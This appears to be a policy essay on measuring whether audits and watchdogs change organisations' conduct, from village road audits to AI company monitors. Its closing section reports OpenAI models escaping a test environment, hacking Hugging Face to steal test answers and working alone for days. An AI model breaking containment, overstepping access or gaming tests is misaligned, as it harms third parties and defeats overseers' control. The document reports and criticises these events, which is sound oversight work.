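The inputs are guesses, and different guesses give different results. If the staff habitually quote outside reports to support decisions they have already made, the 5 per cent should perhaps be 20, and the papers would raise the belief only to 46 per cent. If the researcher had started from 10 per cent instead of 30 and kept the other original figures, the result would be 47 per cent. Writing the guesses down lets a critic see which one to dispute. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian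 updating for impact evaluation*, applied the approach to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. They argue that explicit criteria for collecting and weighing data reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly what supports one's own view.

The Access to Medicine Foundation's own success stories vary a lot by this standard. In 2021 it pointed out that Pfizer could make two drugs more available in low-income countries, and the next year Pfizer launched a scheme that included both. But the scheme aimed to offer all of Pfizer's patented medicines at a not-for-profit price in 45 lower-income countries, so it would have included those two anyway. Their inclusion is almost no evidence that the Foundation influenced Pfizer. The Sanofi case is somewhat stronger evidence. Sanofi chose 30 products for a similar programme, and one was an insulin that the Foundation had named in its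 advice to the company. But the Foundation mentions that the World Health Organization had recently added this insulin to its list of essential medicines, which gave Sanofi a separate reason to include it. Dated drafts of Sanofi's product list might show whether the Foundation's advice affected the choice.

### Estimating misconduct that never happened

Deterrence leaves no report, reform or board paper to trace, and it may not show up at all in the count of findings that most monitors publish. Suppose an organisation commits 100 breaches in a year and its monitor detects 20 per cent of them, which makes 20 findings. The monitor then improves and detects half of all breaches, and the organisation, which now expects to be caught, commits only 40. The monitor again reports 20 findings, although breaches have fallen by 60 per cent.

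If the organisation had not reacted, the better monitor would have made 50 findings, and readers would probably have concluded that misconduct was increasing. A fall in findings is equally ambiguous, because there may be less misconduct or the monitor may be lazier.

The solution is to estimate the detection rate separately. One method is to plant known faults, as medical laboratories do with test samples. If the monitor finds five of ten planted faults, its detection rate is about 50 per cent, so 20 real findings suggest about 40 breaches. Another method, adapted from the way biologists count fish, is to have two inspectors search independently and count how many breaches both find. If each finds 20 breaches and ten are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40. If only four are the same, the estimate is 100. The estimate tends to be too low when some breaches are easier to find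 than others, because both inspectors find the obvious ones.

Neither method shows why misconduct fell. To find out why, the researcher still needs a comparison, or evidence that people in the organisation held back because they expected the monitor to catch them.

### Contribution analysis

John Mayne set out contribution analysis in a 1999 paper for Canada's Office of the Auditor General, as a way for managers to make better use of the performance figures they already had. In *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001), he described the steps needed for "a credible contribution story". By 2008, in *Contribution analysis*, he was offering the method for cases where an experiment is not practical.

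Contribution analysis starts from a theory of change, a written account of how the work should lead, step by step, to the result. The evaluator gathers the existing evidence for each step, drafts a claim, considers what a sceptic would attack, looks for more evidence on the weak points and revises the claim. According to On Think Tanks' *Contribution analysis by John Mayne* (2010), Mayne thought a causal conclusion was justified if the theory was plausible and at least some of the key people accepted it, the activities took place, the expected results followed in order, and the evaluator had either ruled out other influences or acknowledged their share.

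An active monitor can easily meet the first three conditions if it publishes a report, the press covers it, the company announces a reform, and everyone agrees that publicity can work. Only the fourth condition separates the monitor's effect from other causes, so a reader short of time should turn to that part first. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, by Kane, Levine and colleagues, adapts the method to advocacy and sensibly includes rival explanations in the theory of change before anyone gathers evidence.

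A monitor can contribute to a reform that would soon have happened without it. Mayne came to think of causes as packages. A critical report, a new chief executive and an attentive regulator might together be enough to bring about a reform, when no one of them would be enough alone. The report is then a contributing cause. But if a pending lawsuit would have forced the same reform a month later, the monitor's work brought it forward by only a month. A donor deciding whether to renew a grant needs to know how much sooner the reform happened, as well as whether the monitor contributed.

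According to *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), a review of 53 publications, Mayne at first regarded counterfactual designs as superior but grew more sceptical of them from about 2008. He argued that in complex settings nobody can isolate one programme from its surroundings. He still recognised that funders would ask how much difference a programme had made, and worked with colleagues on ways to estimate it. *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg, 2023) describes his changing views on whether contribution analysis could, or should, answer counterfactual questions.

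The method also takes a lot of resources. Two experienced users quoted by Nielsen and Lemire say they can't promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. Some evaluators say they use the method but don't follow its steps. Nielsen and Lemire propose quality standards, including one for testing alternative explanations systematically.

Technopolis Group (2016) evaluated the drug company ranking using a theory of change with several routes by which a ranking might influence a company, such as competition for a high place, learning from others, and pressure from investors or campaigners. Its staff interviewed people at ranked and unranked companies and studied five ranked ones in depth. They concluded that the clearest effect was on learning, because the ranking's criteria gave companies a fuller idea of what they could be doing. An unexpectedly low place had been a "wake-up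 call" in several companies, although companies insisted that they wanted to do better in absolute terms, not to beat their rivals. Companies would want people to think that, so competition may matter more than the interviews suggest. Paul Engel, who chaired the group overseeing the study, admitted in the Access to Medicine Foundation's *How the Access to Medicine Index inspires stronger action by pharma companies* (2016) that isolating the ranking's impact had been "particularly challenging". He called the result "a plausible indication" of how the ranking triggers change, which seems about right.

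### Does advocacy resist evaluation?

In 2011 Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the standard tools for evaluating services such as job training are "almost wholly unhelpful" for advocacy. Their main example was two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both spent many years and a great deal of money, built broad coalitions and won over parts of business. The health bill became law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly "dumb luck". If similar efforts can end so differently, the outcome of one campaign is weak evidence of how good the campaign was.

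Teles and Schmitt also doubted that evaluators could learn much from tactics or interim goals. Opponents adapt, and flooding Congress with phone calls worked only until everyone did it. A small early victory may convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or it may mobilise the other side. Teles and Schmitt therefore advised funders to judge advocates over many years instead of by single campaigns. They wanted evaluators to work like intelligence analysts, who know the people involved and weigh sources they know to be biased. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. The advocate has to have a bullet ready, but whether it fires on a given day is mostly chance.

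Professional evaluators replied on the Stanford Social Innovation Review website that their field had moved well beyond randomised trials and already had suitable tools. Schmitt and Teles answered that with one of those tools, evaluators could assemble a "logic model" as they liked from 43 components, so the choice was still a matter of judgement and evaluators should admit it.

Staff of the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education reform, disagreed more sharply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They require each advocacy group to state in advance who will achieve what, by when, how much will change, and how anyone will know. They gave the example of a group whose report on teacher evaluation the US education secretary quoted in a 2009 speech, and called the quotation "clear and objective evidence" of impact. It is objective evidence, but only of a response. For a later report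 by the same group, the foundation measured media coverage and downloads.

In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, consultants at Redstone Strategy Group objected to the reliance on intuition. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they noted that experts develop reliable intuition only through long practice with fairly regular events, and politics has little regularity. They instead score a campaign from 1 to 5 on nine conditions, such as an open political opportunity and powerful supporters on the inside, and convert the scores into a probability of success. They do this with and without the campaign, and the difference is their estimate of its contribution. For one American state, they estimated a 90 per cent chance of a stronger renewable energy requirement with grants from the Hewlett Foundation. They put the contribution of the groups it would fund at 50 points,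 which implies a 40 per cent chance without them.

This is the same subtraction as 25 minus 15, except that both numbers are judgements and nobody observes what would have happened without the campaign. A funder can still check its estimates of the chance of success with the campaign. If it gives 40 campaigns a 70 per cent chance each, about 28 should succeed.

Teles and Schmitt are right that one victory proves little, and their critics never really answer the point about luck. But their advice to trust a good judge is incomplete, because a funder needs some way to tell a good judge from a confident one. Teles and Schmitt concede that advocates judge rivals too harshly and friends too generously. A record of dated forecasts, which the Redstone method produces, would help to identify the good judges. Their argument also fits legislation better than it fits most monitoring. Hundreds of people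 shape a law, but usually only a few named managers decide to change a company's policy, and they leave a record in minutes and emails.

### When there are only a dozen organisations

Comparing monitored companies with unmonitored ones is difficult in frontier AI, the development of the most capable models. Suppose a monitor examined six of the 12 companies with published safety frameworks, and four of them reformed, against two of the other six. If six of the 12 were going to reform anyway, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the monitor's favour about 28 per cent of the time. The companies also copy one another, and the same journalists, evaluators and regulators watch nearly all of them, so there is hardly any unmonitored group. The remaining option is careful study of single cases, which depends on what the monitor did before the change.

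The easiest precaution is to name the expected change and its date in advance. The Walton questions work well for this. A monitor might write that by 31 March a certain company will publish safety test results for at least two models that it uses only internally, and that the monitor will check the company's own website. The monitor should also record how likely the change would be without any pressure, preferably as estimated by someone with no stake in the answer. If that estimate is 80 per cent, the monitor should claim very little credit when the results appear.

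Naming the change first matters because, when there are many indicators, at least one is likely to change for reasons unrelated to the monitor. If each of Schiffrin's 88 indicators for journalists had a 5 per cent chance of changing in a given quarter for unrelated reasons, independently of the others, the chance of at least one changing would be 99 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single indicator named beforehand.

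Plans do have to change. The teacher evaluation group set out to learn why schools rarely replaced weak teachers and found a wider problem with how schools rated everyone. The Walton foundation allows formal amendments for that reason. A monitor can do the same if it keeps the original statement alongside the new one and publishes the predictions that failed. Publishing a prediction in advance is risky, because a company may refuse a sensible change to avoid seeming to give in. The monitor can instead deposit the statement with a lawyer or another third party and release it later.

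The statement should cover what the organisation does as well as its rules. From 2013 to 2016 Oxfam pressed the ten biggest food and drink companies to adopt better policies on climate change, land rights and women's empowerment, and it says this led to significant commitments. Oxfam later reported in *Shining a Spotlight* that the companies had acted at the global level, but that progress had stalled in individual countries and supply chains. A second date for checking, a year or two after the first, would reveal this kind of stall.

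A monitor should also keep a dated log of when it sent each finding, to whom, what the company replied and when the finding became public. The log should include other possible causes as they occur, such as a lawsuit, a bill, a competitor's announcement or a staff protest, because a monitor that reconstructs the period a year later will remember its own meetings best. For example, dated drafts and notes from the months before the first safety framework could show who suggested which part, which would help settle how much credit METR and Anthropic each deserve for such frameworks.

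People inside the company know most about why it changed, but they have reasons to give a biased account. Hopkins, in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, warns that some decision-makers avoid crediting outsiders. Others give too much credit. The Access to Medicine Foundation publishes warm endorsements from drug company executives, but it chose which ones to print, and executives gain something by praising the body that ranks their companies. Specific endorsements are more useful because someone with access to the company's files could check them. For example, AstraZeneca executive Pam Cheng says the 2024 ranking identified a weakness in how the company planned access to drugs in late-stage development, and that the company then raised the share covered from 80 to 90 per cent. Mayne argued in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* that stakeholders' opinions about a contribution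 are not central to establishing it.

Interviews are useful mainly for finding documents and dates. The interviewer should be independent of the monitor, ask what led to the change before mentioning the monitor, and count how many people bring up the monitor unprompted. It helps to interview someone who opposed the change, since they have less reason to tell a flattering story about it. Former employees may talk more freely, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents them, but they won't know what happened after they left.

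## What have controlled studies of audits found?

There are too few AI companies to compare, but Brazil has thousands of town halls and India has thousands of factories. Researchers can therefore randomly choose which organisations are audited, or how, so that other reasons for reform affect the groups about equally. The best of these studies also measure conduct or harm directly, for instance by digging into a road to measure how much gravel it contains.

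### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were surfacing dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel in 2003 and 2004. Each village had a grant of about $8,800 from a national programme, and an official who billed for more gravel than the village had bought could keep the difference. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken assigned audits at random by subdistrict, because officials might otherwise have been frightened by audits in neighbouring villages. The 283 villages chosen learned, after winning their grants but before buying any materials, that auditors would definitely come.

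The accounts alone can't reveal this kind of theft, since a village has to account for every rupiah it receives. So once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from each one to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this to estimate what each road had cost and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. The team also built test roads, where nobody stole anything, to see how much material is lost in ordinary construction.

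In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, about 27.7 per cent of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit. The 8.5-percentage-point gap is about 30 per cent of the share missing in the first group. If audits had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about six times in 100. Counting the smaller works that villages built alongside the road widens the gap to 9.1 points, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in 100.

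The gap for the roads alone fell to 4.8 points when Olken compared villages only within the small groups of subdistricts that had gone into the draw together. This comparison effectively discards 13 of the 50 groups, because all the usable villages in each had the same result in the draw. Olken settles on an overall figure of about eight points, which seems fair, though the true effect on the roads may be a good deal smaller.

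The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction and others only afterwards, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. A visit to a finished road can't change how the village built it, so officials must have stolen less because they expected the visit.

Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural. Half the villages had not kept the expenditure ledger properly, and 17 per cent lacked some receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. They had more to fear from their neighbours, because the auditors read the findings aloud at an open village meeting. In an earlier version of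 the paper, Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

Some of the corruption also changed form. Officials who expected an audit gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check for. Law schools adapted to their monitor in a similar way when they gave temporary jobs to their own graduates.

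Olken also tested a cheaper method, monitoring by the villagers themselves. Project officials already had to explain their spending at public meetings, and in some villages the team handed out hundreds of invitations to these meetings, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing spending did not fall measurably on average. The invitations reduced the amount missing from wages, perhaps because villagers knew what they were owed. They had no effect on the amount missing from materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost.

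### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's comptroller-general, a federal body, has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to check how they spent federal money. It hires auditors through a competitive exam and pays them well, which makes them harder to bribe. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, about one in seven of them more than once.

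In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities drawn in the same audit lottery, some of which had, by chance, been audited before. Those with an earlier audit had 7.9 per cent fewer corrupt acts than those facing their first. The audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, as one might expect if they work through fear, which may stop officials stealing without making them more competent.

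This figure and Olken's measure different things. On Java, missing money fell by about eight percentage points, or 30 per cent of what had been going missing. In Brazil, the number of corrupt acts fell by 8 per cent of its usual level. The Brazilian study measured the effect of a past audit on corruption among officials who had not been promised another, so a smaller effect is unsurprising.

The 7.9 per cent is probably an underestimate, because audits elsewhere also deterred corruption in the comparison group. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent for each additional neighbour audited. Where there were no local media to spread the news, a neighbour's audit made no difference. Avis and colleagues estimate that a previous audit saved about 355,000 reais per municipality a year, or 567,000 including the effect on neighbours. Both estimates assume that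 losses fall in proportion to the number of corrupt acts, which would be wrong if mayors gave up only the small frauds.

The auditors also supplied the measure of corruption, so a mayor who had learned to hide it would look reformed. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it, but they had no independent measurements like those of Olken's engineers.

Avis and colleagues also asked why corruption fell. An audit might help voters remove corrupt mayors, make mayors afraid of losing the next election, or make them afraid of the police and the courts. The researchers built a mathematical model of mayors and voters, fitted it to the data, and attributed 72 per cent of the fall to fear of the police and the courts. This estimate is less certain than the 7.9 per cent figure because it depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the lottery. But it fits with the finding that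 an audit raised the likelihood of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20 per cent, or roughly 30 cases on top of 140. The increase was concentrated in places with their own judicial district. By this estimate, a donor who judged the audits by the number of mayors removed from office would miss most of their effect.

Two other studies that Avis and colleagues describe suggest that expecting an audit matters. In May 2009 the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and the share of their purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. In Puerto Rico, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement had faded by later rounds of audits.

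### Factories that chose their own auditors

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor. An auditor could work for the same factory for only three years running and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

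Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, in partnership with the state's pollution regulator. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
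- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that factories typically paid.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats more closely earned more.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those factories, 29 per cent of the audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit, and many were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit.

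Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the factories under the new one, so the reform did not work by attracting more honest people. Replacing the auditors but keeping the old terms would have achieved little.

About six months after the last audits, a survey of both groups found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories under the new system than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The result depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine because those factories had long records of breaking the limits.

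The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The reductions came from the worst polluters, many of which were still over the limit afterwards. Accurate audits deterred only these factories because only they risked a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than one in ten cases when a factory was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases when a factory was over ten times the limit.

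The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The bonus for accuracy may have had an effect of its own, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues accept that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that, per factory, the reform brought benefits of about $7,300 and cost about $1,300.

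Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the experiment's design. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, it issued guidelines in 2015 that require auditors to be assigned at random. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, reports that the regulator also followed the advice to pay auditors a predetermined fee. Both organisations have an interest in showing that their research gets used, but a change in official guidelines is easy to check.

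### Who pays the auditor in other industries

The Gujarat study is the only experiment of its size on this question, but researchers have found similar problems in other trades. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews this research for what it implies about AI audits. Car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones, and emissions-testing stations that fail cars lose customers. Credit rating agencies, which also depend on the companies they grade, show the same pattern.

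Extra business can compromise a monitor as much as the audit fee itself. Testing stations with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the emissions standards. Consultants who advised on chief executives' pay recommended higher salaries when they also sold the company other services. But at least one study, of experts who reported on takeover bids, found that the prospect of further work did not affect the quality of their reports.

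An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had visited before. Rotating auditors might reduce this leniency, but the evidence is mixed. In one study, companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a new lead auditor took over, which suggests that rotation helps. But a new auditor also has to learn how the company works, which can take a long time.

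Most of this evidence is observational, and companies that buy extra services from their auditor may differ from others in ways that also affect the audit. But studies in unrelated industries have repeatedly found the same result, and the one large experiment is consistent with it.

Companies can also influence an audit without choosing or paying the auditor. One of the studies in the review examined how the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers monitored companies, and found that its audits had missed several major violations. The study's author blamed this partly on managers, who had screened the information and interviews beforehand. An auditor paid from a central pool could still miss violations in this way if it relied on the company to select the evidence.

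### More inspections in Gujarat

Alongside the audit reform, Duflo's team doubled the rate of official inspections at some of Gujarat's factories and spread the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers think the extra visits achieved little because the factories were chosen at random. When the regulator chose, it concentrated on the factories it suspected, so half of all factories got less than one visit a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. The researchers estimate that an inspection the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That figure comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little.

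The Gujarat audit reform assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one. The Gujarat inspection study instead chose which factories to inspect at random, so inspectors could not use what they already knew. Despite that drawback, choosing targets at random may make sense where the monitor knows very little, or where people would suspect it of targeting its political enemies. The second reason might apply to a federal body auditing Brazilian mayors.

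### Letters to politicians

Warning people about a monitor may be enough to change their behaviour, even if the monitor does nothing new. For *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Nyhan and Reifler sent a series of letters to randomly selected state legislators in several US states in the months before the November 2012 elections. The letters warned that being caught by fact-checkers making questionable statements could damage the legislators' reputation and chances of re-election. Legislators who got the letters were substantially less likely to receive a negative rating from fact-checkers or to have their accuracy questioned in public.

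In their 2014 manuscript, Nyhan and Reifler explain that earlier research had raised doubts about whether fact-checks correct the public's mistaken beliefs. They reasoned that fact-checkers might still do good by making false claims riskier for politicians. The experiment supports this idea, with two reservations. First, fact-checkers examine only a small fraction of what state legislators say, so few legislators get a bad rating with or without a letter, and a handful of cases can change the result. Second, the study counted only the false claims that somebody caught. A legislator could avoid a bad rating by checking facts more carefully, but also by saying less or making vague claims that nobody can check.

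### Face analysis after Gender Shades

The best-known test of whether publicity changes AI products began in early 2018 with *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The paper reported that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. It named the three suppliers: IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested those three products and also tested two that the first audit had not covered, from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

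Within seven months of the first audit, all three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

| Supplier | Named in the 2018 audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
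| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is a natural comparison rather than a randomised experiment, so the named and unnamed companies may have differed in size, skill or plans for new versions. The bigger weakness is that the table has no earlier error rates for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell whether their products were also improving. The gap between the groups is uneven, since IBM's error rate after the audit was not much better than that of Kairos. And because the re-test used the same photographs of members of parliament, the named companies may have improved specifically on that kind of picture.

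Even so, the audit probably had an effect. The named companies improved most for the group *Gender Shades* had highlighted, and they did it within months. A general improvement in the technology could also have cut errors, but it would be a coincidence for three companies to make such large gains on the same weakness so soon after the publicity.

The companies later made changes that error rates don't capture. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police forces until a federal law covered it, and Amazon stopped police use of its product for a year, then extended the ban indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed gender. The audits had helped to make the case against this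 software, but the protests and years of campaigning by civil rights groups also put pressure on the companies, and it is impossible to separate their effects. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that people still struggle to understand the real-world impact of such audits.

### Which AI audits led to action

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how typical *Gender Shades* was. It surveys 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with work by selected journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and government bodies. It defines an audit as any independent assessment of a particular AI system that aims at accountability, so many of the auditors it covers are watchdogs with no access to the company.

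They found that few of the academic audits led to an obvious change. The exceptions included *Gender Shades* and some studies of datasets, one of which led to the withdrawal of a collection of 80 million images. Academics mostly wanted to publish a measurement and rarely demanded anything specific. Only 14 per cent of the abstracts of papers on particular products, models or algorithms mentioned accountability.

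Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, a newsroom that covers technology, led large technology companies to make changes and regulators to act. In one resulting settlement, the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements. Campaigners also had an impact, often through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction in Idaho against an algorithm that had cut support for people with developmental disabilities.

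Birhane and colleagues found much less evidence of change after audits by hired auditors. HireVue, which sells tools for screening job applicants, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its software and defined the audit's scope. HireVue later stopped analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. Hired auditors' work is often confidential, though, so Birhane and colleagues could have missed changes that clients made without announcing them.

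Their main practical conclusion is that an audit has more effect when it names a particular target and says what that target should do. Specific findings are easier for campaigners and regulators to use and harder for a company to deflect. They also argue that an audit's goals, scope and publicity matter more than whether the auditor is hired or independent, or whether the audit comes before or after a product's release. This advice is sensible, but the review can't prove it. Its authors, who include Raji, a contributor to the face-analysis study, picked prominent organisations outside academia, took evidence of impact from the auditors' own reports as well as from news stories, and had no comparison group. A journalist who names a company may also have chosen it because a scandal was already building.

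### What the effective designs had in common

In the studies where monitoring worked, the organisations expected that they would or might be checked, and they could not prevent it. An audit was certain on Java, but a smaller chance also worked in Brazil and Gujarat, where those being monitored could not influence the draw. Brazilian municipalities behaved better when they knew they had a one-in-four chance of an audit, and auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when they knew that somebody would repeat a fifth of their readings.

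People also have to believe that an audit can lead to a penalty. An invented example shows why much theft remained on Java even when an audit was guaranteed. Suppose an official can steal $1,000, and the punishment is equivalent to losing $10,000. Auditors find proof in 20 per cent of the cases they examine, and the authorities act on a quarter of those. With a 4 per cent chance of an audit, the official's expected loss is $20. With a guaranteed audit it is $500, which is still less than the $1,000 gain. For the expected loss to exceed the gain, the auditors would have to find proof more than 40 per cent of the time, or the authorities would have to act on it more often.

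The same arithmetic applies to Gujarat's extra inspections. A factory slightly over the limit had little reason to fear a visit, so a second visit added little deterrence. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found something similar in American data on water pollution. An additional fine reduced violations far more than an additional inspection did, cutting the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants in the state reacted almost as strongly as the fined plant. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. The study was not an experiment, and regulators may have imposed fines when violations were about to fall anyway.

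A penalty need not be financial, since village heads on Java and American legislators seem to have worried about their reputations and about elections. But both had to face voters, so a monitor that relies on publicity needs to know who would punish the organisation after reading the report, and whether the organisation would care.

In all the successful cases, the organisation also had no say in who examined it. Government auditors went to the Javanese villages and the Brazilian municipalities, outside researchers chose which face-analysis products to test, and the auditors in Gujarat were assigned at random. Government auditors can be dishonest, but Olken could check the honesty of those in Indonesia. They gave better marks for administration to villages where the engineers found less money missing, without seeing the engineers' results.

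Most of the studies combined these features, so it is hard to say what any one of them would achieve alone. The closest thing to a test is a pair of experiments in Gujarat that involved the same regulator and the same kind of factory. Doubling the number of inspections had little effect. Auditors had a much larger effect once factories could no longer choose or pay them, even though they visited no more often than before.

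## What have groups that watch AI companies from outside changed?

A few small groups publicly grade AI companies or point out when they break their promises. AI companies can't choose these monitors, just as Brazilian mayors couldn't choose the federal auditors. But the groups have no legal right of access, so the companies decide how much they see. The only penalty the groups can impose is bad publicity. Based on the controlled studies, we should expect them to affect what companies publish more than what companies do.

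### Who watches, and how

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that Tyler Johnston founded in 2024, checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker grades the 16 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. When the frameworks were due in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. It also credited several frameworks with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models. Its Watchtower dashboard records changes to the frameworks and alleged breaches of them.

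The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, grades nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in the areas they know about, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade is an average.

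SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates the companies' published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for that part of its own index. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, compares what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the newest of the six, a tracker, in December 2026. It's the only one based mainly on the group's own tests of the models.

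The other five depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues show why this is a problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on their safety commitments to the US government, using only the companies' own documents. The average was 54 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company has poor security or that it prefers not to describe its good security. In either case, the company could raise its score by publishing more about its security.

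### An ambiguous sentence at OpenAI

The most closely documented dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs several safeguards, including protection against the model acting deceptively when OpenAI's staff use it heavily. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". But according to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

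The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model working against its developer's intentions. It argued that this also broke California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and its staff's judgement suggested that the model lacked this autonomy.

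One weakness in that defence is that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, lists it among the abilities for which the company was still developing evaluations. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the public benchmarks for autonomous work. A company may well find that its policy is badly worded, but it should fix the wording before the release that depends on it.

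Little visibly followed for five months. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Then in July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Johnston asked where the safeguards were now, since the model "clearly has long-range autonomy". He and other critics thought it had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer the specific question but promised a technical report.

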